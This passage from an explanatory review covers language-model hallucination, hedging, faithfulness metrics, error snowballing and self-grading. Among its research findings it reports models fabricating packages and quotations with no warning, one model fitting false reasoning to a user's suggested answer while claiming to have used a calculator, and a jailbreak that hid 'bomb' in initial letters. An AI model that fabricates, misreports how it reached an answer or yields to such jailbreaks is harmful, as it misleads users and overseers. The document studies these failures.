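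The evidence that rewards encourage guessing is strongest for rewards used directly in training. When researchers stopped rewarding only right answers, models abstained more. The claim that public leaderboards keep developers from making this change is harder to test. A developer can accept a lower accuracy score, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scored 2 points below o4-mini on SimpleQA but gave about a third as many wrong answers.

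OpenAI's larger model from the same release, gpt-5-thinking, abstained much less often on that test. OpenAI reports that, without web access, it got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, which leaves about 5% for abstentions. Its predecessor, o3, got 54% right and 46% wrong, so it almost never abstained.

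## Why does the wording not reflect how unsure the model is?

A model that is unsure of an answer could give it with a hedge such as "I think" or "possibly", rather than stating it flatly or abstaining. Models seldom do this unless asked, and when they do, the hedges match their intrinsic uncertainty only loosely. Ordinary training does little to correct this. Pretraining teaches a model where people hedge, and the raters in post-training see one answer without seeing how much the model's other answers would have differed from it.

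### Hedges in the training text

If a biographer writes that Ilse Vannerholt, the invented botanist, was "probably" born in Tartu, the word records the biographer's doubt. Even if other training text confirms the birthplace, the pretraining loss on that sentence is lowest when the model predicts "probably". The opposite case, in which the writer knows a fact that the model hasn't learned, does more harm. An encyclopedia editor looks up a birthday and states it without a hedge. From thousands of such entries, a model can learn to state birthdays without hedges even if it fails to learn the dates.

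Imitating human writing could produce some useful hedging by accident, because writers hedge more about poorly documented subjects, which models also tend to know less about.

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted such phrases in part of the Pile, a public pretraining dataset. The text they used came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

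| Phrases | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help used more phrases of certainty than people giving it. Those asking wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those replying wrote things like "I think this should work for you", where the hedge is often just politeness.

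The researchers also added phrases like these to trivia questions and had GPT-3 continue the text. On one set of questions, the model gave the right answer 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% of the time after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Averaged over four sets of questions, accuracy was 40% after phrases of certainty and 47% after phrases of doubt. If the model had learned to connect certainty with being right, it should have been more accurate after phrases of certainty.

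This fits the imitation explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody retrained the model on text whose writers express certainty differently, and much of the drop came from verbs such as "realize", which presuppose that the answer is true. The experiment also tests how a given phrase affects the answer that follows, whereas an assistant has to choose its own phrase.

A more direct test is to train a model on hedges that match its uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from a model, added hedges that matched how much the answers varied, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They report that the models then hedged more faithfully, without a change in the underlying distribution of answers. The models evidently had a usable signal of their own uncertainty, or something that correlates with it, but ordinary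 training hadn't connected it to their wording.

### How human feedback affects hedging

Post-training with human preferences seems to make models hedge less often. In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and indicate how certain they were. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, and the versions trained on human preferences did the reverse.

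The researchers then tested an open reward model, a program trained on human preferences to score answers during post-training. They gave it questions about capital cities with replies that differed in their opening phrase. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies that opened with a phrase of certainty 0.82, and replies that opened with a phrase of doubt −1.86. Training a model against such scores would push it towards plain statements, however unsure it was.

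The preference data behind the reward model show a much smaller effect. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Raters also slightly preferred plain text to text with phrases of certainty. They weren't comparing identical claims with and without a hedge, so the hedged texts may also have been worse in other ways.

### Measuring faithful uncertainty

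In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a way to measure the gap between a model's wording and its intrinsic uncertainty. They call a response faithful if the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's confidence in it.

To estimate the confidence, researchers ask the model the same question $k$ more times and count how many of the new answers $A_i$ contradict the original claim $A$:

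$$\text{conf}(A)=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A_i \text{ contradicts } A].$$

Decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, is the probability that a reader would give the claim judging only by its wording. For a response with $n$ claims,

$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\bigl|\text{dec}(A)-\text{conf}(A)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a user asks for Vannerholt's birthday and the model answers 3 March. Ten further samples give 3 March four times, 14 June three times, 9 September twice and 21 November once. Six of the ten contradict the answer, so the model's confidence in it is 0.4. The table shows scores for some possible replies, using made-up but plausible values for decisiveness.

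| Reply | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her birthday is 3 March." | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Her birthday is probably 3 March." | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| "It may be 3 March, but I'm not sure." | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| "She was born in the first half of the year." | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last reply makes a vaguer claim that seven of the ten samples support, so the model can state it more firmly.

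The score doesn't depend on her real birthday, so the third reply still scores 1.0 even if that date is 14 June. Yona and colleagues defend this as a feature in their 2026 paper. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, which a model could in principle report even when it can't tell whether the answer is true. How much that helps a reader depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which a later section covers.

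The measurement is approximate. If a model would repeat its answer 40% of the time, an estimate from ten samples will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and one from the 20 samples used in the 2024 study by about 11. Researchers also rely on another language model to judge contradictions and decisiveness. In the 2024 study, confidence scores based on the judge's decisions correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. Decisiveness is harder to judge. In a later study with a different judge, the judge's decisiveness scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.67.

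### Hedging every answer equally

Suppose a model, when asked the same questions again, would repeat half of its answers 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If it adds "probably" to every answer, and readers take that to mean a 60% chance, the wording is exactly right on average. But readers can't use it to tell the stable answers from the unstable ones, and a fixed confidence figure of 60% would have the same problem.

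The faithfulness score doesn't fully penalize this. Each answer scores 0.7, whereas stating all of them flatly would average 0.6. The model would appear to improve, although readers still couldn't learn anything about any particular answer from its wording.

The 2024 study compares models with different levels of confidence by sorting their answers into ten confidence bins and giving each bin equal weight. On this measure, called cMFG, a model that never hedges scores 0.5. Uniform hedging scores higher, although Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for any wording unrelated to confidence. Wording fixed at a decisiveness of 0.9 scores about 0.59, and wording fixed at a decisiveness of 0.5 scores 0.75. A score somewhat above 0.5 may therefore mean only that a model hedges more often.

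### How closely wording follows confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested three Gemini and two GPT models on factual questions and scored how well the models' wording matched their uncertainty. Without special instructions, the models never hedged, even when their sampled answers disagreed, and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge uncertain answers, the best score was 0.70. But they often hedged answers they would have repeated if asked again, and didn't hedge some answers that changed between samples.

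*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. It found that models without special instructions wrote with a decisiveness near 1.0 even when they were very uncertain. The table gives average cMFG scores for some of the models. The last column shows scores using whichever of several simple prompts worked best on each set of questions.

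| Model | No instruction to hedge | Best simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 |

(A model that states everything flatly can score below 0.5 if a set of questions produces few answers at the higher confidence levels.)

None of these averages exceeds 0.62, a score a model could reach by hedging every answer slightly. MetaFaith also proposes a remedy of the same name, in which a language model writes longer instructions that tell another model to reflect on its confidence and express it in the answer. This raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new responses 83% of the time. The faithfulness score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from hedging in the right places.

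Methods that try to match confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. Two of them lowered cMFG, a measure of faithfulness, from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Matching accuracy and being faithful to the model's own confidence are different goals. Suppose a model is 40% confident that someone's birthday is 3 March, but its answers about obscure birthdays are right only 10% of the time. Wording that matches its accuracy should express 10% confidence, while faithful wording should express 40%.

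A model might also use hedges consistently, but with meanings of its own. For example, it could always attach "perhaps" to answers it would repeat 80% of the time, and a reader could learn this. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the model's average confidence in sentences containing it.

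The meanings of phrases shifted from task to task. For GPT-5, the average confidence for a phrase on one task predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.11 on the same task and 0.26 on others. Within a task, different phrases had similar averages, although confidence in individual answers usually ranged from 0 to 1.

Most models seemed to rank the phrases in a similar order on different tasks, but this consistency came largely from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking. In most of the others, the choice of hedge added little information beyond whether the model hedged at all.

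Good scores for matching wording to uncertainty wouldn't show that a model is reporting its own state. Yona and colleagues warn in a 2026 paper that a model could learn a rule such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. That rule would often produce the right wording, but the model would also hedge on obscure facts it had learned well.

### Reasoning and criticism

Models express their confidence better after writing out their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models trained to reason are better calibrated, and that their calibration improves as the reasoning gets longer. Qwen3 was also better calibrated with its reasoning mode on, and ordinary models improved when the prompt included three examples of slow reasoning. The gain seems to come from writing out the reasoning, without the need for special training.

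One plausible reason is that a model writes out the alternatives when it reasons. If it has written that a birthday might be in March or in June, both months are part of the text it uses to produce the confidence figure. Without the reasoning, the alternatives exist only as probabilities of words it didn't write.

A model that is better at reporting its confidence may still not answer cautiously. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often express doubts in their reasoning but leave them out of the final answer. Yona and colleagues note that reasoning models can be better at expressing confidence while hallucinating more.

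A model's confidence also depends on things unrelated to the evidence for its answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, models answered a question, received advice attributed to another model and then gave a final answer. They kept their first answer more often when they could see it. When it was hidden and the advice opposed it, they changed their answer up to 85% of the time.

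The language models gave opposing advice too much weight. In a statistical analysis of the change in confidence, opposing advice had a coefficient of −0.48, while supporting advice had one of 0.09. The same language model can therefore be overconfident in an answer it has just written and underconfident once someone objects. Lowering its confidence overall would correct the overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence.

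### Confident fabrication in code

Models' responses to impossible programming requests indicate how often they add a warning when they make something up. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 such requests. Some asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm and others for software that doesn't exist, such as the JavaScript package "dotenv-vault-lite". DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote installation instructions, usage examples and a security tip for that package.

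Dasu and colleagues define hallucination as code or claims with no basis in real software or mathematics, even if the model adds a warning. By that definition, 54% of the responses to impossible requests were hallucinations. The table shows how the models presented their hallucinations, a small number of which were on solvable tasks.

| Behaviour | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Complete code with no warning | 66% |
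| A warning, followed by the code anyway | 19% |
| Code that solves a different task without saying so | 13% |
| Unfinished, repetitive or missing output | 1.5% |

About 36 of every 100 impossible requests produced a confident fabrication. In one, gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from an Intel manual. Such answers are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish harmful software under a name that a model has invented.

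The three models that hallucinated least added a warning to 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. The share is higher partly because these three models produced far fewer hallucinations without a warning. Per 100 impossible requests, the two oldest models gave a warning and then fabricated code about 3 or 4 times, and hallucinated without a warning about 84 times. For the three models that hallucinated least, the figures were about 8 and 19.

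Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a suspicious request and only later learn to refuse it. That is possible, but they compared different models rather than following one through training. The trend across all 17 models was also weak and could be chance ($p=0.06$), and the judge's labels for the behaviours matched human labels on only 67% of a small sample.

The test also doesn't show whether the wording matched each model's uncertainty, since each model answered each request only once. The form of the request mattered too. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for internal documentation and 43% of those from someone learning the language, though these groups contained different tasks. They treated a correctly spelled fictional JavaScript package as real 94% of the time, but a misspelled real package name 14% of the time.

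### What readers infer from the wording

Readers treat an unhedged answer as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI system's reply. They chose to rely on the system about 90% of the time when the reply began by expressing certainty, and almost as often when it began with a plain statement. When it began by expressing doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

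Overconfidence also had lasting effects. In a longer game, the system gave five wrong answers with phrases like "I'm sure" during the first 20 of 50 rounds. Its wording was reliable after that, but participants made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds. When the system instead hedged on five right answers early on, participants recovered to 98%.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model's explanations convey its confidence to readers. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for both.

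| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were a moderately good guide to whether an answer was correct, but readers were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

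Longer explanations made this worse. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation that followed. Readers' confidence followed the wording, but they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only the opening phrase. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the opening phrases without regard to the model's confidence.

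The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers were reanalyzing existing responses and chose cutoffs to suit the data, so a new group of readers might benefit less. The matched wording also didn't help readers answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could better recognize a doubtful answer, but most didn't know enough to replace it with a right one.

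## Why can smooth text be unstable or contradict itself?

A model can write smoothly about a subject it knows little about because the preceding text leaves it almost no choice for most tokens. Only a few tokens involve a real choice, such as which year or reason to give. If the model chooses differently at one of them, the words that follow fit the new choice and read just as well.

### Forking tokens

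Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how unevenly uncertainty is spread across the tokens a model writes. They had Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. At just over half of them the entropy was below 0.01, which means one option had nearly all the probability. Only 20% of tokens had an entropy above 0.672, which is close to that of a coin toss if they used natural logarithms.

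The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, pieces of formulas and fragments of code. The highest-entropy tokens were often words that steer what follows, such as "however", "suppose" and "because". Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens".

They then changed the temperature only at the forking tokens, or only at the others. Lowering it at the forking tokens hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it worked far better at the forking tokens than at the others, where it could produce nonsense. A model can evidently vary its choice of token at some points but has very little room to do so at the rest.

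High entropy alone doesn't show that a choice is important. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan a solution, and that most only vary the phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) proposes a better test, which is to swap in another token, let the model continue and see whether the outcome changes.

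### One token, four biographies

The earlier example of the invented botanist Ilse Vannerholt shows how such a swap can change an answer. Twenty runs produced four different reasons for the end of her career. Suppose that in each run the model has written "She gave up research in 1931 after" and now picks the next token.

| Next token | Probability | How the text might continue |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.30 | the university refused her a post. She taught at a girls' school and left her mosses to a former pupil. |
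| "a" | 0.25 | a lung infection kept her out of the bogs. A colleague finished her second survey. |
| "marrying" | 0.25 | marrying a timber merchant from Riga. She moved there that summer and brought up three children. |
| "moving" | 0.20 | moving to Stockholm, where she had no laboratory. She made a living translating textbooks. |

Nothing in the training text supports any of these, but each is a consistent story because the school, the colleague and the children all follow from the token before them. A reader who sees one version has no reason to suspect that there are three others.

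The uncertainty is also easy to miss in an average over the sentence. The entropy at the fork is about 2 bits, but if the other 15 tokens have 0.1 bits each, the average is only about 0.2 bits per token.

A model may also choose what to say several words before it says it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Steering those features at the line break changed the final word, while steering them at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so writing word by word doesn't rule out planning. The choice that leads to a questionable claim can therefore come several words before the claim itself.

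### When an early error becomes a premise

Once a model writes a claim, the claim stays in the text and affects every later token. In ordinary writing, the sentence after a claim usually builds on it, so a model trained on such writing gives a supporting sentence a higher probability than a retraction. An early error can therefore lead to more errors, an effect researchers call snowballing.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 500 yes-or-no questions of each of these types:

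- whether a given number is prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
- whether a list of 12 flights contained a route between two cities (it never did)

These questions take several steps to answer, but GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98% of the time. As with short trivia answers, the first token determined the answer. GPT-4 got 17% of the questions right and ChatGPT got 40%.

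Whenever a model answered wrongly, it then justified the answer. GPT-4, for example, wrongly denied that 9677 is prime, explaining that it equals 13 × 745 (which is 9685). In a new conversation, it correctly replied that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In the same check on the other false justifications, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

Those figures may slightly overstate how well the models recognize false claims. Every claim in the check was false, so a model that rejected every claim would also have done well. But the same models had just answered "Yes" to many questions about senators and flights, so a general habit of saying "No" is an unlikely explanation. In most of these cases, the model could have avoided the false claim but wrote it anyway because it fitted the answer already given.

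Sampling at a higher temperature didn't help, but asking the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors included a claim it could reject when asked about it separately, because a mistake in an early step carried over into later ones.

Current reasoning models work through such questions before they answer, so a premature "Yes" is less of a problem for them. Long factual answers are a harder test because each contains many claims. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had open models write such answers with their reasoning mode off and used Claude with web search to check each claim. In the smallest Qwen3 model, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 80% of those that followed an unsupported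 one, a ratio of 1.08. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and about 50%, a ratio of 1.71.

Some of this clustering may have nothing to do with snowballing. If a model has learned much less about a botanist's family than about her publications, its errors will cluster in the paragraph about her family. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that some topics are harder than others, but it doesn't rule out differences within a topic.

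An intervention gives better evidence of cause. At points where the model and a stronger one disagreed sharply, Chakrabarti adjusted the next-token probabilities to reduce the spread of that disagreement while keeping its average the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. When Chakrabarti made the adjustment only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. But the adjustment lowers the probability of tokens that are very unlikely under the stronger model, so part of the gain could come from the stronger model's knowledge.

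Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable holds only in relative terms. The table compares unsupported claims at the start and end of long answers. The end figures are calculated here from the reported relative increases.

| Model | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | about 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | about 42% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | about 28% |

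The largest model's error rate rises by the largest factor because it starts so low. That model's last claims are still much more reliable than the smallest model's first ones. Part of the rise may also come from people and models presenting the best-known facts first.

The model's own uncertainty fades quickly after an error. Chakrabarti found that entropy jumped when a model began its first unsupported claim, then halved within a single token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. After "marrying a timber", the word "merchant" is easy to predict, whether or not there was a wedding. (Semantic entropy, a detection method that compares repeated answers, also gives a weaker warning about these follow-on errors.)

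Errors can also pass from one model to another. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false statements through a chain of four AI agents, each working from the previous one's output. A statement that started as a bare figure, which a checker could compare with a reference value, ended up inside an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 percentage points over the four stages, and 24% of the false statements were never detected.

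### Do errors compound exponentially?

Snowballing resembles an older and more sweeping argument about word-by-word generation. If every token has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong, the chance that a text of $n$ tokens contains no error is

$$P = (1-e)^n .$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being an error, a text of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being free of errors ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) trace this form of the argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 called such models "exponentially diverging and doomed".

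The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Arbuzov and colleagues propose separating a small number $k$ of key tokens, which depend on distant parts of the text or on general knowledge, from the rest:

$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

About 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, according to one measurement. Suppose each of these key tokens has a 1% chance of being wrong and the others are never wrong. A text of 1,000 tokens then has 90 key tokens and a 40% chance of containing no error. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, that chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

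But if 9% of tokens are key at every length, the decline is still exponential, only slower. At 10,000 tokens, the chance drops to about 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that $k$ grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing once the main facts are settled. If $k$ stopped at 50, the chance would stay at about 61% however long the text became. This assumption is plausible for an argument that relies on the same few facts throughout, but less so for a biography with new dates in every paragraph. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and both error rates on a single benchmark.

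In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

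Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored only whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so carrying forward a wrong total didn't count as a new mistake. By turn 100, accuracy had dropped somewhat even when every earlier reply was correct, which shows that length alone had an effect. It dropped further as the share of errors increased, and larger models were no less affected.

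This is cleaner evidence of snowballing than the clustering of false claims in long answers, since the researchers controlled the errors and every step was equally hard. Reasoning before each reply stopped the earlier mistakes from affecting the models. GPT-5 with reasoning could complete more than 2,100 steps in a single turn before its chance of a flawless run fell below half. Under the simple formula, that would imply an error rate of about 0.03% per step. Chakrabarti's results come from models with reasoning off, so they may not apply to models that reason.

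At the same average error rate, snowballing leaves more texts entirely correct than the exponential argument predicts, but the faulty texts contain more errors. Suppose a text makes ten claims, and on average one claim in ten is false. If the errors are independent, as the exponential argument assumes, 35% of such texts contain no error, and the rest have 1.5 errors on average. Now suppose that a claim has a 50% chance of being false when the one before it is false, and about a 5.6% chance otherwise, which keeps the average at one in ten. Then 54% of the texts contain no error, and the rest have 2.2 errors on average.

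### Contradicting text that is already there

A model can contradict text that is still in its context. Zhang and colleagues included the complete list of flights with their flight questions, but both models answered more than half of the questions wrong, inventing connections that the list ruled out. In Sinha and colleagues' task, a wrong total conflicts with the previous total and a number in the prompt. These contradictions are easy to detect because the tasks are artificial. A user is more likely to overlook one in an essay, where the two conflicting sentences may be a page apart.

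Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed itself from one sentence to the next. They hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word, began to explain and then refused. Until the first sentence ended, nearly every likely next token continued the explanation. The model could change direction when the sentence ended, and asking it not to use punctuation could delay the refusal.

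In that example, grammar and consistency led the model to finish a sentence it would otherwise have refused to write. A model might likewise finish a false sentence and then follow it with a true one. That is an extrapolation from one unusual prompt, and the researchers could trace only part of the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues did see GPT-4 admit a wrong answer and revise it in a few cases. An open correction like this is much more useful to a reader than two conflicting statements in the same confident tone.

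### Answers that change between runs

When a user asks the same question again, the model can choose a different continuation early in its answer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three wrong dates for one person's birthday. Answers can also be unstable when the model is able to answer the question, as Google DeepMind showed with a benchmark of easy tasks published on 24 November 2026.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variations. A model attempts each prompt four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct. The table gives some of the results reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

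| Model | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

On a single attempt, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly, but they passed only 86% of the families on average. A score based on one attempt can therefore hide a lot of inconsistency.

Astra answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on one attempt. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of the families ($0.978^{16}$), but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors are concentrated in a few families that are difficult for it, and it is very consistent on the others.

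These rates overstate how often a model will get an easy question wrong in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing. Most of the failures also have little to do with text, since about 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. Faisal reports that human raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, which is below Astra's rate. The raters didn't have to answer each prompt four times, so the family scores have no human equivalent.

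Questions about public life are closer to what people ask chatbots. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Staff then annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

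Full Fact found many reliable answers and a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The report covers only 22 questions, so it is better evidence that such failures reach the public than of how common they are.

An answer can also change from one day to the next because a company has updated the model or a web search has returned different pages. Repeating the question many times within an hour, with search turned off, would separate the effects of sampling from these other causes.

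### Explanations fitted to an answer

Asking a model to explain its answer is a common but unreliable way to check it, because the explanation can be a product of the answer, as GPT-4's factorization of 9677 was. This can happen even when the model writes the explanation first.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation in which it had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5. The model can't compute that cosine directly. When the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand and got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is the value that makes the product 4. (The true cosine is about 0.755.)

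The researchers found that the model worked backward from the suggested answer to the cosine, although its reasoning appears to run the other way. Features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for dividing 4 by 5, and these led to 0.8. Suppressing any of these groups of features moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model produced new steps that ended at the new number.

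When the user didn't suggest an answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though their method could have missed one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. The model worked out that the square root of 64 is 8, and it still gave the right answer when the user suggested a wrong one.

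All three explanations would look equally orderly to a reader. These cases can't show how often models fit their written reasoning to an answer in ordinary use, because the researchers picked artificial problems and had a clear idea of what they would find. Their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and it didn't reveal why the model used the suggestion.

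Zhang and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 and ChatGPT sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps. So reasoning can improve a model's accuracy, as it did with the running totals, even when it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

### The same falsehood every time

Even if changing answers are a warning sign, a stable answer isn't necessarily true, because a model can repeat the same falsehood every time. Setting the temperature to zero would make nearly every answer to the Vannerholt question give the refused post as the reason, because "the" is the most probable token at the point where the answers diverge. The model would still give that token a probability of only 0.30, and there would be no evidence for the story.

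Models repeat some falsehoods consistently at any sampling temperature. A model's guesses about a birthday may vary from sample to sample, but a strong association can lead it to the same wrong answer every time. Arbuzov and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning mistakes tended to differ between samples, while gaps in knowledge tended to make every sample fail in the same way.

This limits what a user can learn by asking several times and taking the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues describe an experiment in which that method raised accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It works when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over five independent samples is then right 68% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40%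 of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, and taking more samples makes it wrong more often.

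## Can a model tell its own truths from its errors?

A model can only partly tell its own truths from its errors. Several measurements of a model, such as how often its repeated answers agree, tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On factual questions, their AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. But a developer who used them to remove nearly all errors would lose many right answers too. Researchers disagree about whether models lack the information needed to do better, or whether better methods could extract it.

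### Asking a model to grade its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had base models with up to 52 billion parameters grade their own answers. A model first answered a question, such as "Who was the first US president?" The researchers then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They use the term P(True) for the probability the model gave to "A".

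Answers that the largest model rated as more than 50% likely to be right were far more accurate than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Without examples in the prompt, the scores clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. Adding 20 graded examples improved calibration more than it improved AUROC, a measure of how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. In one example, the question is who was the third US president, and the list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each. The model then judges the answer "James Monroe". The list may help because it puts the model's uncertainty into the text. The gain was smaller for long answers such as computer programs.

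Smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to grade. A model's own errors are hard for it to catch because they were fairly probable continuations when it wrote them.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the fraction that were correct as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two-thirds. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's predictions.

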